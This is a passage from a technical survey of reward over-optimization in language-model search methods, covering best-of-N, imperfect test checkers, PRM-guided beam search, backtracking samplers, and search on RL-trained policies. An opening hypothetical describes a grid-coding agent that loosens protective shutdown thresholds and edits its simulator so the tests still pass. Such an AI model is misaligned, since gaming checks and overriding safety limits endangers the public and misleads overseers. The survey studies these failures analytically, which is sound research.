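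They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. It applies to an agent that maximizes the proxy reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from a harmless, uninformed policy. Under a mild condition, some choice of proxy and penalty strength does better than the uninformed policy, however little information the developers can supply. The theorem gives no way to find that strength. To illustrate what too little penalty might do, they imagine a coding agent for an electricity grid whose reward is based on outages and simulation tests passed. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass.

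### Checkers that pass wrong answers

Many searches use a pass/fail check, such as a test suite, instead of a graded score, and draw new samples until one passes. If a sample is correct and passes with probability a, and is wrong but passes with probability b, then unlimited resampling returns a correct answer with probability

a/(a + b)

With a = 0.20 and b = 0.05, the ceiling is 80%, so no amount of search can match a stronger model that is right 85% of the time on its first attempt. A proof checker has no such ceiling because its b is zero. If it sometimes rejects valid proofs, the search only needs more samples.

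*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this ceiling on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. It used the original tests as the checker and much more thorough test suites as the true standard. Weaker models had lower ceilings because a larger share of their passing programs were wrong. Several of them couldn't match one attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited samples. One program meant to return the positive numbers in a list wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Incorrect programs that passed also followed naming and style instructions less well than correct ones.

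More attempts can also make the average result worse. Attempts are independent, so on any one task the expected share of passing answers that are correct stays the same. But the search finishes easy tasks early, so later attempts go to hard tasks, where a passing answer is more likely to be wrong. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of a correct answer per attempt and no wrong answers that pass. On the other half, each attempt has a 1% chance of giving a correct answer and a 4% chance of giving a wrong answer that passes. A correct answer is worth 1, and giving up is worth 0.

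| Attempts allowed | Correct | Wrong but passes | Net value if a wrong answer costs 1 | Net value if it costs 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 45.5% | 2.0% | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 50.5% | 3.9% | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 54.0% | 16.1% | 0.38 | −0.10 |
| Unlimited | 60.0% | 40.0% | 0.20 | −1.00 |

The best limit is two attempts in one case and one in the other, even though the table ignores the computation used. In Stroebl and colleagues' experiments, a penalty of 4 made the best number of attempts five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models. At higher penalties, it was zero for some models. The rate of false passes rose much more slowly for some model families than for others, and the researchers found no clear reason. People wrote the tests in these experiments, so the numbers don't carry over to tests that a model writes for itself.

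*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that wrong outputs from stronger generators pass fixed checks more often. This can be consistent with the earlier finding if a stronger model makes fewer mistakes but the ones it makes are harder to detect. Suppose a weak model is wrong 60% of the time and 10% of its wrong answers pass, while a strong model is wrong 10% of the time and 30% of its wrong answers pass. The strong model's ceiling is higher, at 97% compared with 87%, but the checker is three times as likely to miss any given mistake. An error rate measured with the weak model would be misleading for the strong one, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* recommends measuring it again whenever the generator changes.

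Adding judges doesn't reliably help. If several language models vote on whether to accept an answer and tend to make the same mistake, a larger panel can accept wrong answers more often. For example, if each judge independently has a 60% chance of accepting a particular wrong answer, a majority of nine judges accepts it 73% of the time.

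## Search scored at every step

In best-of-N, the reward model's errors affect only the choice of which complete response to return. A search that scores partial solutions makes a similar choice at every step, and each choice also determines which partial solutions the search continues from.

Step-level beam search continues only the partial solutions that a process reward model (PRM) ranks highest. Some PRMs predict whether the latest step is correct. Others, often called value models, predict whether the partial solution will lead to a correct answer. A search that keeps 4 of 32 candidates at each step drops the other 28 unfinished.

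The search permanently drops a good path if the PRM underrates it, while continuations of an overrated bad path take places in the next round from other paths. In best-of-N, an overrated response does harm only if it wins, and it doesn't affect the other responses. If beam search loses its last good path at step two, it spends the remaining steps developing solutions that are probably wrong. By the chain rule, repeated selection also raises the limit on how far the search policy can move from the learned policy, so a pattern that the PRM overrates can become far more common than under best-of-N.

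### How many candidates a noisy scorer can handle

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, carry over to language models the overestimation that members of the same group had found in Atari agents. They model a single selection among n candidates. One candidate is correct and has a true quality Δ above that of the n−1 wrong ones, and every score has independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. By the winner's curse, the best-scoring wrong candidate has an undeserved bonus of about

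σ√(2 ln(n−1))

The correct candidate is a single draw and gets no bonus on average. Setting the bonus equal to Δ gives the largest useful pool:

n = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

In their version of beam search, each of k paths gets k continuations, so the pool has k² candidates.

| Δ/σ | Largest useful pool | Largest useful beam width |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 |
| 3 | 91 | 9 |

Cutting the noise by a third raises Δ/σ from 2 to 3 and allows a pool about eleven times as large. Dalal and colleagues therefore recommend improving the scorer before widening the beam.

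The formula is too pessimistic. For small pools, the square root overstates the bonus. Using the exact average maximum of normal variables raises the limit at Δ/σ = 2 from 8 candidates to about 28. A more serious problem is that the formula adds only wrong candidates as the pool grows, whereas a language model that writes more candidates also writes more correct ones. If 20% of candidates are correct and Δ/σ is 1, the top-scoring candidate among 16 is correct 56% of the time, even though the formula limits the useful pool to 2.6. With a constant share of correct candidates and independent normal noise of equal size, a higher score always makes a candidate more likely to be correct, so a larger pool always helps. A wide search can do worse than no search only if the scorer's errors are systematic.

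The experiments used 5,975 questions from MR-BEN, a reasoning benchmark with ten subjects, and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One scorer was the model's own perplexity, a measure of how surprising it finds the text, with lower perplexity counting as better. The other was a PRM trained on mathematics. The table gives accuracy in percent, first without selection and then at a beam width of 4:

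| Model | Perplexity | PRM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 71.3 → 71.4 | 71.7 → 75.1 |
| Llama | 59.7 → 54.3 | 59.2 → 65.4 |
| Mistral | 42.4 → 38.5 | 42.3 → 51.2 |

The choice of scorer clearly mattered. Whether perplexity made search harmful is less certain, because the two declines are not much larger than their standard errors. If the declines are real, they suggest that perplexity favors some wrong steps, such as fluent but empty ones, rather than merely being noisy.

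Dalal and colleagues didn't measure Δ or σ, so the results are consistent with the formula but don't test its numerical predictions. They also didn't try widths above 4, so the experiment doesn't show where the PRM's gains end. At a width of 4, a single run on one subject already took about a week on one GPU. Mistral gained 8.5 of its 8.9 points at a width of 2 and did worse at 3 than at 2 or 4.

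A developer can look for warning signs, such as small gaps between the top scores, without knowing the right answers. On one biology question, perplexity-guided search rejected the correct path because its score was 0.009 lower than a wrong path's. Across the biology questions, the top two scores were within 0.1 of each other in 44% of 2,770 selections. When margins are this small, the ranking is close to random. Dalal and colleagues also suggest comparing a width of 2 with no selection on a small set of problems before trying a wider search.

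### How the risk depends on depth and width

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, follow the risk through a whole solution. They call a partial solution viable if some continuation of it reaches the correct answer. A PRM's score is the true value plus a bounded bias and independent normal noise. Suppose a pool has N₊ viable and N₋ non-viable candidates, and the search keeps only the top one. Their theorem states that, for any number a, the search picks a non-viable candidate with probability at least

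Φ(a)^N₊ · [1 − Φ(a + Γ/σ)^N₋]

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Γ is the largest lead that any viable candidate has over any non-viable one before noise. The first factor is the chance that no viable candidate gets noise above a·σ. The second is the chance that at least one non-viable candidate gets noise above a·σ + Γ.

With 16 candidates and Γ = σ, even the best choice of a gives a failure probability of at least 4% if eight candidates are viable and at least 30% if only two are. Search with the same PRM is therefore more likely to fail when the base policy is weak, because fewer of the candidates are viable.

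Failure probabilities compound with depth. If every step has at least a 4% chance of failure, the search has lost all viable paths at least a third of the time after ten steps and 71% of the time after thirty. Keeping w paths helps because the search then fails only if at least w non-viable candidates outscore every viable one. In the example with two viable candidates, keeping four paths lowers the minimum failure probability from 30% to about 7%.

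Writing more candidates raises the chance that at least one is viable, but it also adds non-viable candidates that might get a lucky score. If each candidate has a 10% chance of being viable, a pool of 4 contains no viable candidate 66% of the time, and a pool of 16 only 19% of the time. If the scoring errors are only independent noise of equal size, as in the calculation above, the first effect is larger at any single step. Shared bias can reverse this, because more candidates then means more copies of the same overrated idea.

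The depth result depends on failures being permanent. Under a literal reading of the definition, almost every partial solution is viable, because a model can always write that it made a mistake and start again. The theorem fits best where the base policy rarely recovers from its errors, and the compounding is slower for a model that often checks and corrects its work.

### Keeping candidates that differ

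The search method that Joo and Klabjan propose targets the shared errors. They assume that a PRM makes similar errors on similar partial solutions, and choose the set with the best worst-case total. In this maximin search, the set of m candidates to keep is the one that maximizes

Σ_i s_i − B · √( Σ_i Σ_j K_ij )

where s_i is a candidate's score, K_ij is the similarity of two candidates on a scale from 0 to 1, and B limits the size of the errors. Both sums run over the chosen set. The second term is exactly the largest total error that the set could have if the errors vary smoothly with similarity.

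Suppose the search must keep two of three candidates with scores of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.80. The first two are nearly identical, and the third is unrelated to either. With B = 0.3, the two highest scorers are worth 1.78 − 0.3 · √4 = 1.18, while the first and third are worth 1.70 − 0.3 · √2 = 1.28, so maximin search keeps the first and third. With B = 0.1, it would keep the two highest scorers, as ordinary beam search does.

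Joo and Klabjan tested two small models on four sets of math problems with budgets of 16 and 64 paths, which makes 16 settings. Ordinary PRM-guided beam search did worse than best-of-N in nine of them and better in five. Maximin search had the best result outright in ten settings and tied for it in four. The accuracies on MATH-500, in percent, are typical:

| Model and budget | Best-of-N | PRM-guided beam search | Maximin search |
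| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 16 | 75.2 | 72.4 | 76.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 64 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 16 | 63.4 | 63.2 | 63.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 64 | 65.8 | 66.4 | 70.2 |

The paper's headline average improvement of 17% to 35% over ordinary guided search comes mostly from two competition sets with 30 problems each, where solving one or two more problems can be a large relative gain. On the two larger sets, the difference ranged from −0.2 to +4.4 percentage points. Maximin search takes almost no extra compute, though, and its accuracy fell less when Joo and Klabjan added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the PRM's output. On 100 problems, ordinary guided search lost 12.7% of its accuracy and maximin search lost 1.4%.

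### Guided search against repeated sampling

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with sampling the same number of complete solutions. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct. The generators were Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, each with its own value model and PRM as scorers.

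With one finished solution, guided search was well ahead. On GSM8K's grade-school problems, search with the PRM led by more than 20 percentage points, but it had fallen behind by 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On the harder MATH problems, search with the value model fell behind at 4 solutions. At 32, it trailed by about 20 points, and search with the PRM trailed by nearly 30. Guided search fell behind despite generating far more text, since it wrote eight candidates for every path it kept.

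For DeepSeekMath, the lead or deficit of guided search in percentage points depended on the difficulty of the problems:

| MATH problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
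| Level 5, left out of training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

To find the cause, Yu, Li and Wang examined searches that used the value model and kept 8 of 64 candidates. They completed each partial solution several times and counted it as valid if any completion was correct. In 77% to 89% of the failures, there was a step where valid candidates were available but the search kept none of them. These mistakes were most common where few of the candidates were valid.

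Part of the gap comes from lost variety. The solutions that survive a beam search often share their early steps, and therefore any early mistake, whereas thirty-two independent solutions are separate attempts. Coverage gives full credit for this variety because it assumes that someone can recognize the correct solution, which is realistic for formal proofs but not for problems whose answers nobody can check. Best-of-N with a weak reward model may miss correct solutions that repeated sampling has found, so beam search's deficit could be smaller in final accuracy than in coverage.

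Yu, Li and Wang also tried sampling candidates at random, giving those with higher scores a better chance of selection. This increased how often the search kept a valid candidate by about 2 percentage points on GSM8K and up to 12 on problems unlike the training data. Scoring a rollout of each candidate instead of the candidate itself also increased this rate, by 2 to 6 points. They measured both changes at individual selections, so the results don't show how many more problems a whole search would solve.

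### Small value errors in a long response

Search can sample exactly from a reweighted base policy in a single pass by choosing each step at random in proportion to a suitable score. In the reweighted policy, each response y has a probability proportional to π_base(y) · w(y), where the weight w(y) is e^(βr(y)) for exponential tilting. Define the value V of a partial response as the average weight of the base policy's completions of it. The score for each candidate step is then its base probability times the V of the partial response it produces.

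A learned V is never exact. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) shows how small errors add up. In its example, the base policy writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* at random, and the weight is 1 for any string without a *c* and 0 for the rest. A correct sampler would write *a* and *b* equally often. If the learned value is 10% too high whenever the latest letter is *a*, the sampler writes *a* 52.4% of the time.

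This hardly matters in a string of 10 letters, where no event's probability is off by more than 6 percentage points. The largest error is about 19 points for 100 letters and 55 points for 1,000. It grows with the square root of the length until it approaches its maximum of 100 points. All the strings are still valid, so the error doesn't lower the reward here, but it would if strings with too many a's were worse in some way that V didn't capture.

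A delay in the learned value can do more damage than a small bias. In another of their examples, the correct sampler writes a 1 at each position 73% of the time. The learned value is right except that it lags one step behind, so it is the same for both possible next symbols. The sampler using this value therefore writes a 1 half the time, like the base policy, even though the value would show one step later whether the last choice was good.

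### Beam search with exact values

Even a perfect value function can mislead beam search if it measures how the base policy would do on average. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example with random strings of zeros and ones. For a length of 20, a string that starts with 1 always earns a reward of 1/512. A string that starts with 0 earns a reward of 1 if its last ten symbols are all 0, and nothing otherwise. The base policy produces that ending one time in 1,024, so through the first ten symbols, every string that starts with 0 has a value of 1/1,024, half the value of a string that starts with 1.

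Every string that starts with 1 looks twice as good as one that starts with 0. By the tenth symbol, 512 strings start with 1, so a beam search that keeps 512 or fewer drops every string that starts with 0 and ends with a reward of 1/512. For strings of length H, the beam width must exceed 2^(H/2−1) to keep any that start with 0. Sampling in proportion to value starts with 0 a third of the time. In those cases, following the values in the second half leads to a reward of 1, so the average reward is at least 1/3.

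This doesn't contradict the improvement guarantee for rollout, which only rules out doing worse than the base policy. The base policy's average reward is 1.5/1,024, and beam search with exact values does slightly better. If the values measured the best possible continuation instead, beam search would find the best string even with a width of one.

### Backtracking

Rohatgi and colleagues correct for errors in the estimated values by letting the sampler delete steps as well as add them. Their algorithm, VGB, is a random walk on the tree of partial responses. The weight for adding a step is the step's base probability times the estimated value of the resulting response. The weight for deleting the last step is the estimated value of the current response. The walk stays where it is half the time, a technical requirement of the proof.

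The walk is more likely to enter an overrated partial response, but also more likely to back out of it, by the same factor. In the long run, the traffic between a partial response and its extension v is proportional to π_base(v) · V(v) in both directions. The errors at intermediate steps therefore cancel, and the walk visits each complete response in proportion to π_base(y) · w(y). This requires the exact weight w(y) for complete responses. If the estimated values are within a constant factor of the true ones, the number of moves needed to reach this distribution grows roughly as the square of the response's length. The walk may stop at an unfinished response, and repeating it until it returns a complete one raises the number of moves to roughly the cube of the length. For a response with 100 steps, that is about 10,000 moves for one walk and a million with repeats, ignoring constant factors.

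Under a weaker condition on the average error, the algorithm still gives typical good responses a reasonable probability, but it needs more computation. An ordinary bound on the mean squared error isn't enough for any algorithm that sees only the estimated values, because the average error can be small even when the estimates give no information about the few partial responses that matter.

The researchers tested VGB on small tasks and, to save time, stopped its walk at the first complete response, a shortcut the theory doesn't cover. When a 0.5-billion-parameter model wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB reproduced the correct distribution of lengths better than step-by-step sampling, with an error score of 70 instead of 92. The two methods did about equally well on two other measures. VGB needed more computation in most of the experiments.

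Backtracking corrects for errors in the scores of partial responses, but not in the final score. If w comes from a flawed reward model, VGB converges to exponential tilting by that model's reward.

### When beam search provably improves with compute

*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a positive result for beam search. The search ranks partial responses by the base policy's own probabilities, which it estimates by drawing N next tokens after each partial response. A reward model then chooses among the complete responses. Because the method uses no PRM, the search has no learned step score to exploit.

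Let C be 1 divided by the lowest probability that the base policy gives to any token of the best response. Ordinary beam search can need more than C²/16 samples per partial response, because tokens that are sampled by luck look more probable than they are and crowd out the right one. The proposed version discards tokens whose estimated probability is below a threshold, and it needs a number of samples proportional to C, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a response of L tokens, the total computation grows roughly as L³. Best-of-N may need C^L complete responses, which is about 10^15 when C is 2 and L is 50.

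The guarantee requires that, at every length t, the beginning of the best response be more probable than any other beginning of the same length, by a factor of at least e^(κt) for some positive κ. This is a strong condition because when two beginnings differ only in their last token, that token alone has to supply the whole factor. With κ = 0.1, the right fiftieth token must be about 150 times as likely as any other. Under this condition, the best response is the one the model would write if it always chose its most likely next token, so the theorem is about finding that response when the search can only sample tokens and can't read their probabilities. He and colleagues prove that without the condition, a beam of width one can lose the best response at least three quarters of the time, however many samples it draws.

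Extra compute also does nothing about the final reward model. With a mean squared error of ε² on the base policy's responses, the bound on the loss includes the term

2√(C₁ · C₂ · … · C_L · ε²)

where C_t is 1 divided by the base probability of the best response's token t. If every C_t is 2 and ε² is 0.0001, this term is 0.64 for ten tokens and above 1, the largest possible loss, for twelve. The search error goes to zero as N grows, but this term stays the same. A matching lower bound shows that the dependence is real in the worst case.

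### When step-level scores are worth using

A simple calculation gives the accuracy that a step scorer needs. Suppose a solution has ten steps and one wrong step ruins it. Repeated sampling draws N complete solutions, and an exact checker recognizes any correct one. Guided search follows a single path and chooses among N candidates at each step, which takes the same amount of sampling. To match repeated sampling, the scorer must pick a correct step at least this often:

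| Chance that the base policy gets a step right | N = 16 | N = 160 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 66% | 82% |
| 30% | 40% | 50% |

Guidance is therefore most useful when complete solutions are rarely correct and the budget is small. A larger budget makes the requirement stricter, which fits the reversal that Yu, Li and Wang observed. They also found that scorers are least accurate when correct steps are rare or the problems are unfamiliar, so the requirement in the last row is harder to meet than it looks. A developer needs to measure the scorer's accuracy on the hard problems themselves, because a good average on easier ones doesn't carry over.

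A higher score doesn't show whether search was worth the added optimization pressure. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) complete several partial responses a few times each, estimate which one could lead to the highest reward, and spend the rest of the budget on it. In a simple case of their theory, this search gets at least as high a proxy reward with 1,000 samples as best-of-N gets with 2,400. On 30 competition problems, a 1-billion-parameter model's total reward-model score rose from 93 with best-of-1,000 to 120 with the search on the same budget. They didn't report how many answers were correct.

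Scoring at every step also loosens the bound on how much more likely search can make a rare output. Suppose a search completes 10 partial responses 20 times each, then draws 800 more completions of the most promising one. It can make an output up to 8,200 times as likely as under the base policy, compared with up to 1,000 times for best-of-1,000, which draws the same number of completions.

The effect of the extra optimization pressure from step scores depends on the final check. In formal mathematics, a proof checker rejects every wrong proof, so a bad step score can waste computation or make the search miss a solution, but it can't get a false proof accepted. A developer can therefore use step scores freely and divide the budget between guided search and independent attempts. If a learned reward model makes the final choice, guided search can produce more responses that the model overrates.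 Best-of-N is then the safer default, unless tests against a better judge show that step scores improve the answers.

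## Search on top of a policy already trained against the same reward

The base policy for a search is usually a language model already trained against a reward model or a set of tests. If the search uses the same reward, it selects again for errors that training has already amplified, and its outputs may be much further from the original model than from the trained one.

### Search compared with reinforcement learning

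*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared best-of-N with reinforcement learning against the same reward models. A 6-billion-parameter reward model replaced human judges, labeling the response it scored higher in each of 100,000 pairs as the preferred one. The researchers used 90% of these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against each proxy, using both best-of-N and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Most PPO runs had no KL penalty.

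Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The gold reward followed two different curves:

best-of-N: R(d) = d · (A − B · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (A − B · ln d)

A and B are fitted constants that differ between the methods. The gold reward returns to its starting level at four times the KL divergence of its peak under best-of-N, and at e² ≈ 7.4 times under reinforcement learning. The researchers chose the best-of-N curve after seeing data up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Larger proxies had a smaller B for both methods, so the gold reward declined later.

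Best-of-N needs less KL divergence than PPO both to improve the gold reward and to over-optimize. Much of PPO's divergence comes from changes that do little for the reward. This inefficiency comes more from the training algorithm than from the objective, since Aouad and colleagues found that exponential tilting, the ideal result of KL-regularized training, scales like best-of-N.

Best-of-N and reinforcement learning look much more alike when compared at equal proxy reward. Reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward but reaches a higher peak in gold reward. These experiments therefore give little reason to think that search exploits a reward model more than training does for a given gain in proxy reward. Training can also optimize further in practice, because moving best-of-N from 6 to 10 nats takes 60 times as many samples.

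In this setup, adding a KL penalty to PPO acted like early stopping. It raised the proxy reward at any given divergence but not the gold reward. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings. They also note that errors in the human judgments themselves can't be detected with a gold reward model.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) supports parts of this picture for methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning curve also fit these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

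Gao and colleagues also predicted that training a fresh reward model at k points during optimization would add B · d · ln k to the final gold reward. In simulations with a gold reward model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimization shrank from round to round, but the improvement leveled off after about three rounds. The most robust approach was to restart each round from the original policy, which also keeps divergence from building up.

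### How the two divergences combine

The derivation here does not come from a published source, though each step is standard. For any response, the logarithm of its density ratio to the original model splits in two:

ln(π_search/π_original) = ln(π_search/π_trained) + ln(π_trained/π_original)

Suppose training has produced exactly the exponentially tilted policy, π_original · e^(βr)/Z, where r is the proxy reward and Z is the average of e^(βr) over the original model's responses. Averaging over the search policy's outputs gives

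KL(π_search ‖ π_original) = KL(π_search ‖ π_trained) + β · E_search[r] − ln Z

For best-of-N, the first term on the right is K_N = ln N − (N−1)/N if ties are negligible. The second term contains the winner's average proxy reward, and search raises that average.

Now suppose the proxy reward of the original model's responses has a standard normal distribution. Then ln Z = β²/2, and tilting moves the average reward from 0 to β without changing the spread. The winner of best-of-N scores β + a_N on average, where a_N is again the average maximum of N standard normal draws. The total is

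KL(π_search ‖ π_original) = K_N + β²/2 + β · a_N

The trained policy's own divergence is β²/2, so the last term is the extra divergence from combining training and search. It arises because search favors the same responses that training has already made more likely. With β = 2 and N = 16, the terms are 1.8, 2.0 and 3.5 nats, for a total of about 7.4 nats, compared with 3.8 without the last term. Repeated distillation can similarly move a policy further than the sum of the divergences from each round.

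| β | N | Sum of the separate divergences (nats) | Combined divergence (nats) | Samples from the original model for the same divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16 | 2.3 | 4.1 | 160 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 300 |
| 2 | 16 | 3.8 | 7.4 | 4,300 |
| 2 | 128 | 5.9 | 11.0 | 170,000 |

Rare outputs can gain even more. Suppose an exploit has a proxy reward of 4 and a probability of one in a million under the original model. Best-of-16 on the original model can raise that probability to at most 16 in a million. Training with β = 2 multiplies the original probability by e^(8−2) ≈ 400, and best-of-16 on the trained policy can then raise it to about 0.6%.

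The reward model's errors determine whether the extra divergence does harm. Suppose a response with proxy reward r has a true reward of r − r²/5, which peaks at r = 2.5. Training with β = 2 raises the average true reward by 1.20 over the original model, and best-of-16 alone raises it by 1.28, but the two together raise it by only 1.07. The best N is around 100 for the original model but only 2 or 3 for the trained one, so a developer who chose N before training would need to choose it again afterward.

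Real systems can violate the derivation's assumptions. A pass/fail reward caps the winner's score, so if the original model passes 10% of the time, tilting and best-of-N together can move it at most ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats. If the proxy reward has a heavy upper tail, Z can be infinite, in which case the tilted policy doesn't exist. Training often makes a policy's outputs less varied, so more of the N samples are duplicates and search adds less than K_N.

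PPO also doesn't produce an exactly tilted policy, but the split into two logarithms still holds. A developer who has both models' probabilities can average the second logarithm, ln(π_trained/π_original), over the responses that search returns. Adding K_N to this average gives an upper bound on the total divergence without any assumption about β or the distribution of rewards.

### Human ratings of search after training

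*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) tested this combination with human judges. Its 175-billion-parameter model answered questions by searching and reading web pages, and first learned to do so by imitating human demonstrations. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning, best-of-64 or both, using the same reward model. Judges compared the resulting answers with the imitation model's. They preferred the best-of-64 answers 68% of the time and the reinforcement learning answers 58% of the time. Using both methods was hardly better than best-of-64 alone.

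Nakano and colleagues suggest that training and search over-optimize the same reward model, and that training leaves the policy with less variety for search to choose from. The human ratings don't distinguish between these explanations. The reward model was also trained mainly on outputs from the imitation model and from best-of-N, which may have made it less reliable on the trained policy's answers.

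Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, ran a similar comparison on GopherCite, a DeepMind system that backs up each answer with a quotation. The table gives the percentage of answers that human raters found both plausible and supported by the quotation:

| Method | Short factual questions | Questions asking for an explanation |
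| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised model, one answer | 50.4 | 36.4 |
| After reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9 | 46.3 |
| Supervised model, best-of-64 | 80.0 | 57.9 |
| After reinforcement learning, best-of-N | 74.8 (N = 64) | 66.9 (N = 16) |

On the factual questions, search added 30 percentage points to the supervised model and 14 to the model already trained against the reward, as one would expect if training had already captured some of the same improvement. On the other questions, search added about 21 points to each. With about 120 questions per set, the 90% margins of error are around 7 points, so it isn't clear whether training before search helped or hurt.

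In both of GopherCite's tests, search on the trained policy was clearly better than the policy alone. This is evidence against the idea that choosing among a few dozen samples from a trained policy usually reduces quality. But the raters' standard was itself a proxy for truth, because a quotation can support a false claim. GopherCite's answers rarely counted as truthful on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions.

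No one appears to have made a comparable measurement for current reasoning models, using human or other independent ratings of best-of-N outputs before and after training on the same reward model.

### Tree search with a leftover value model

PPO trains a value model alongside the policy to predict the reward an unfinished response will earn. Developers usually discard the value model after training. *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) used it to guide a Monte Carlo tree search, with the trained policy as the prior. The search ran 50 simulations per token, which by the paper's simple estimate makes generation up to 100 times slower.

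In the main experiment, the policy had to continue negative text in a positive tone, or the reverse. The table gives the percentage of continuations with the desired sentiment:

| Method | Positive | Negative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO policy | 52.4 | 65.3 |
| Best-of-50 on the PPO policy | 51.5 | 65.6 |
| Tree search on the PPO policy | 86.7 | 91.1 |

Training had clearly left room for much more reward. Running PPO for four times as many steps also achieved less than the search, and it made positive text much less natural. The best-of-50 baseline is suspiciously weak, though. About half of the policy's continuations were already positive, so a good selector should often find a positive one among fifty. Liu and colleagues selected the winner with the value model, which seems to have ranked finished texts poorly.

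Human raters more often judged the tree search's text to have the desired sentiment, by 49% to 27% for positive text and 47% to 29% for negative. But they more often judged the PPO policy's text to be on topic, by 44% to 37% for positive text and 50% to 30% for negative. They also found the PPO policy's negative text more fluent. The search therefore improved sentiment but made the text somewhat less relevant. This trade-off isn't inevitable, because in a second experiment on reducing toxic language, raters found the search's text both less toxic and more on topic.

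The gains were smaller for a chatbot trained to be helpful and harmless. Tree search raised the average proxy reward from 1.72 to 1.75, and its win rate with human raters was 5 percentage points higher than the PPO policy's. A simpler search that used the value model to choose each token without looking ahead cut the proxy reward to 0.89. So even a value model trained for a particular policy can guide a search poorly when the search relies on every small difference in the model's scores.

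### Training with later search in mind

If a developer knows that best-of-N will run on the trained model, the average quality of single responses is the wrong training goal. Suppose one policy always writes responses worth 0.6, while another has a 30% chance of writing a response worth 1 and otherwise writes one worth 0. The first is better for a single response, but with best-of-4 and an exact score, the second averages 1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76, while the first stays at 0.6.

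*InfAlign* (2024) adjusts the training reward for this in three steps:

1. Replace the reward of each response with its rank, from 0 to 1, among the original model's responses to the same prompt.
2. Transform the rank with a function chosen for the search procedure, such as best-of-N.
3. Run ordinary KL-regularized training on the transformed rank.

Without any search, the second step is unnecessary, and the rank itself is the right training reward for maximizing the win rate.

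The first step, calibration, also limits the effect of any one extreme score. *InfAlign* reports that it reduced reward hacking, meaning high scores that don't reflect better responses. Exponential tilting by rank shows why, since with β = 10 it can make a response at most about 10 times as likely, however high its original score. Best-of-16 on the resulting policy would raise that limit to about 160. The second step can weaken this protection, because a function that favors the highest ranks also favors any errors concentrated there.

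Another option is to update the reward model as the policy changes. In *AIRL-S*, Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM to distinguish the steps of correct reference solutions from steps that the current policy writes. They used it to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, along with a separate reward for correct final answers, and then used the same PRM to guide search. The PRM's reward for a step simplifies to

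f(step) − ln π(step)

where f is a learned score and π is the current policy's probability of writing the step. The reward therefore falls as the policy comes to favor a step, unless f rises too, which works against the repeated selection in the derivation above.

The trained policy averaged 57.5% without search on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, compared with 48.9% for the Qwen model it started from. The PRM also guided search better than PRMs trained on labeled steps, with several models and search methods. Jin and colleagues measured accuracy against true answers, so these gains are real. But comparing PRMs doesn't isolate the effect of using the same one for both training and search.

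### How much of training search can reproduce

If training mostly makes good responses easier to sample, a search on the original model should be able to find the same responses. *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (Sun, Wang et al., 2026) tested this on pairs of models from before and after reinforcement learning with checkable answers. It counted a problem as solved if any of up to 16 attempts was correct, so there was no reward model to exploit.

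One experiment compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with its trained version on a set of math problems, using the same 24 sampling settings for both. With one, two or four attempts, the trained model did better in all 24 settings. The original model matched or beat it in 2 settings with eight attempts and in 13 settings with sixteen. When the researchers could choose both the sampling method and the number of attempts, the original model could match the trained model's results at every budget they tested.

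Sun and colleagues summarize the exchange rate between the two models as

N_original ≈ α · N_trained^β

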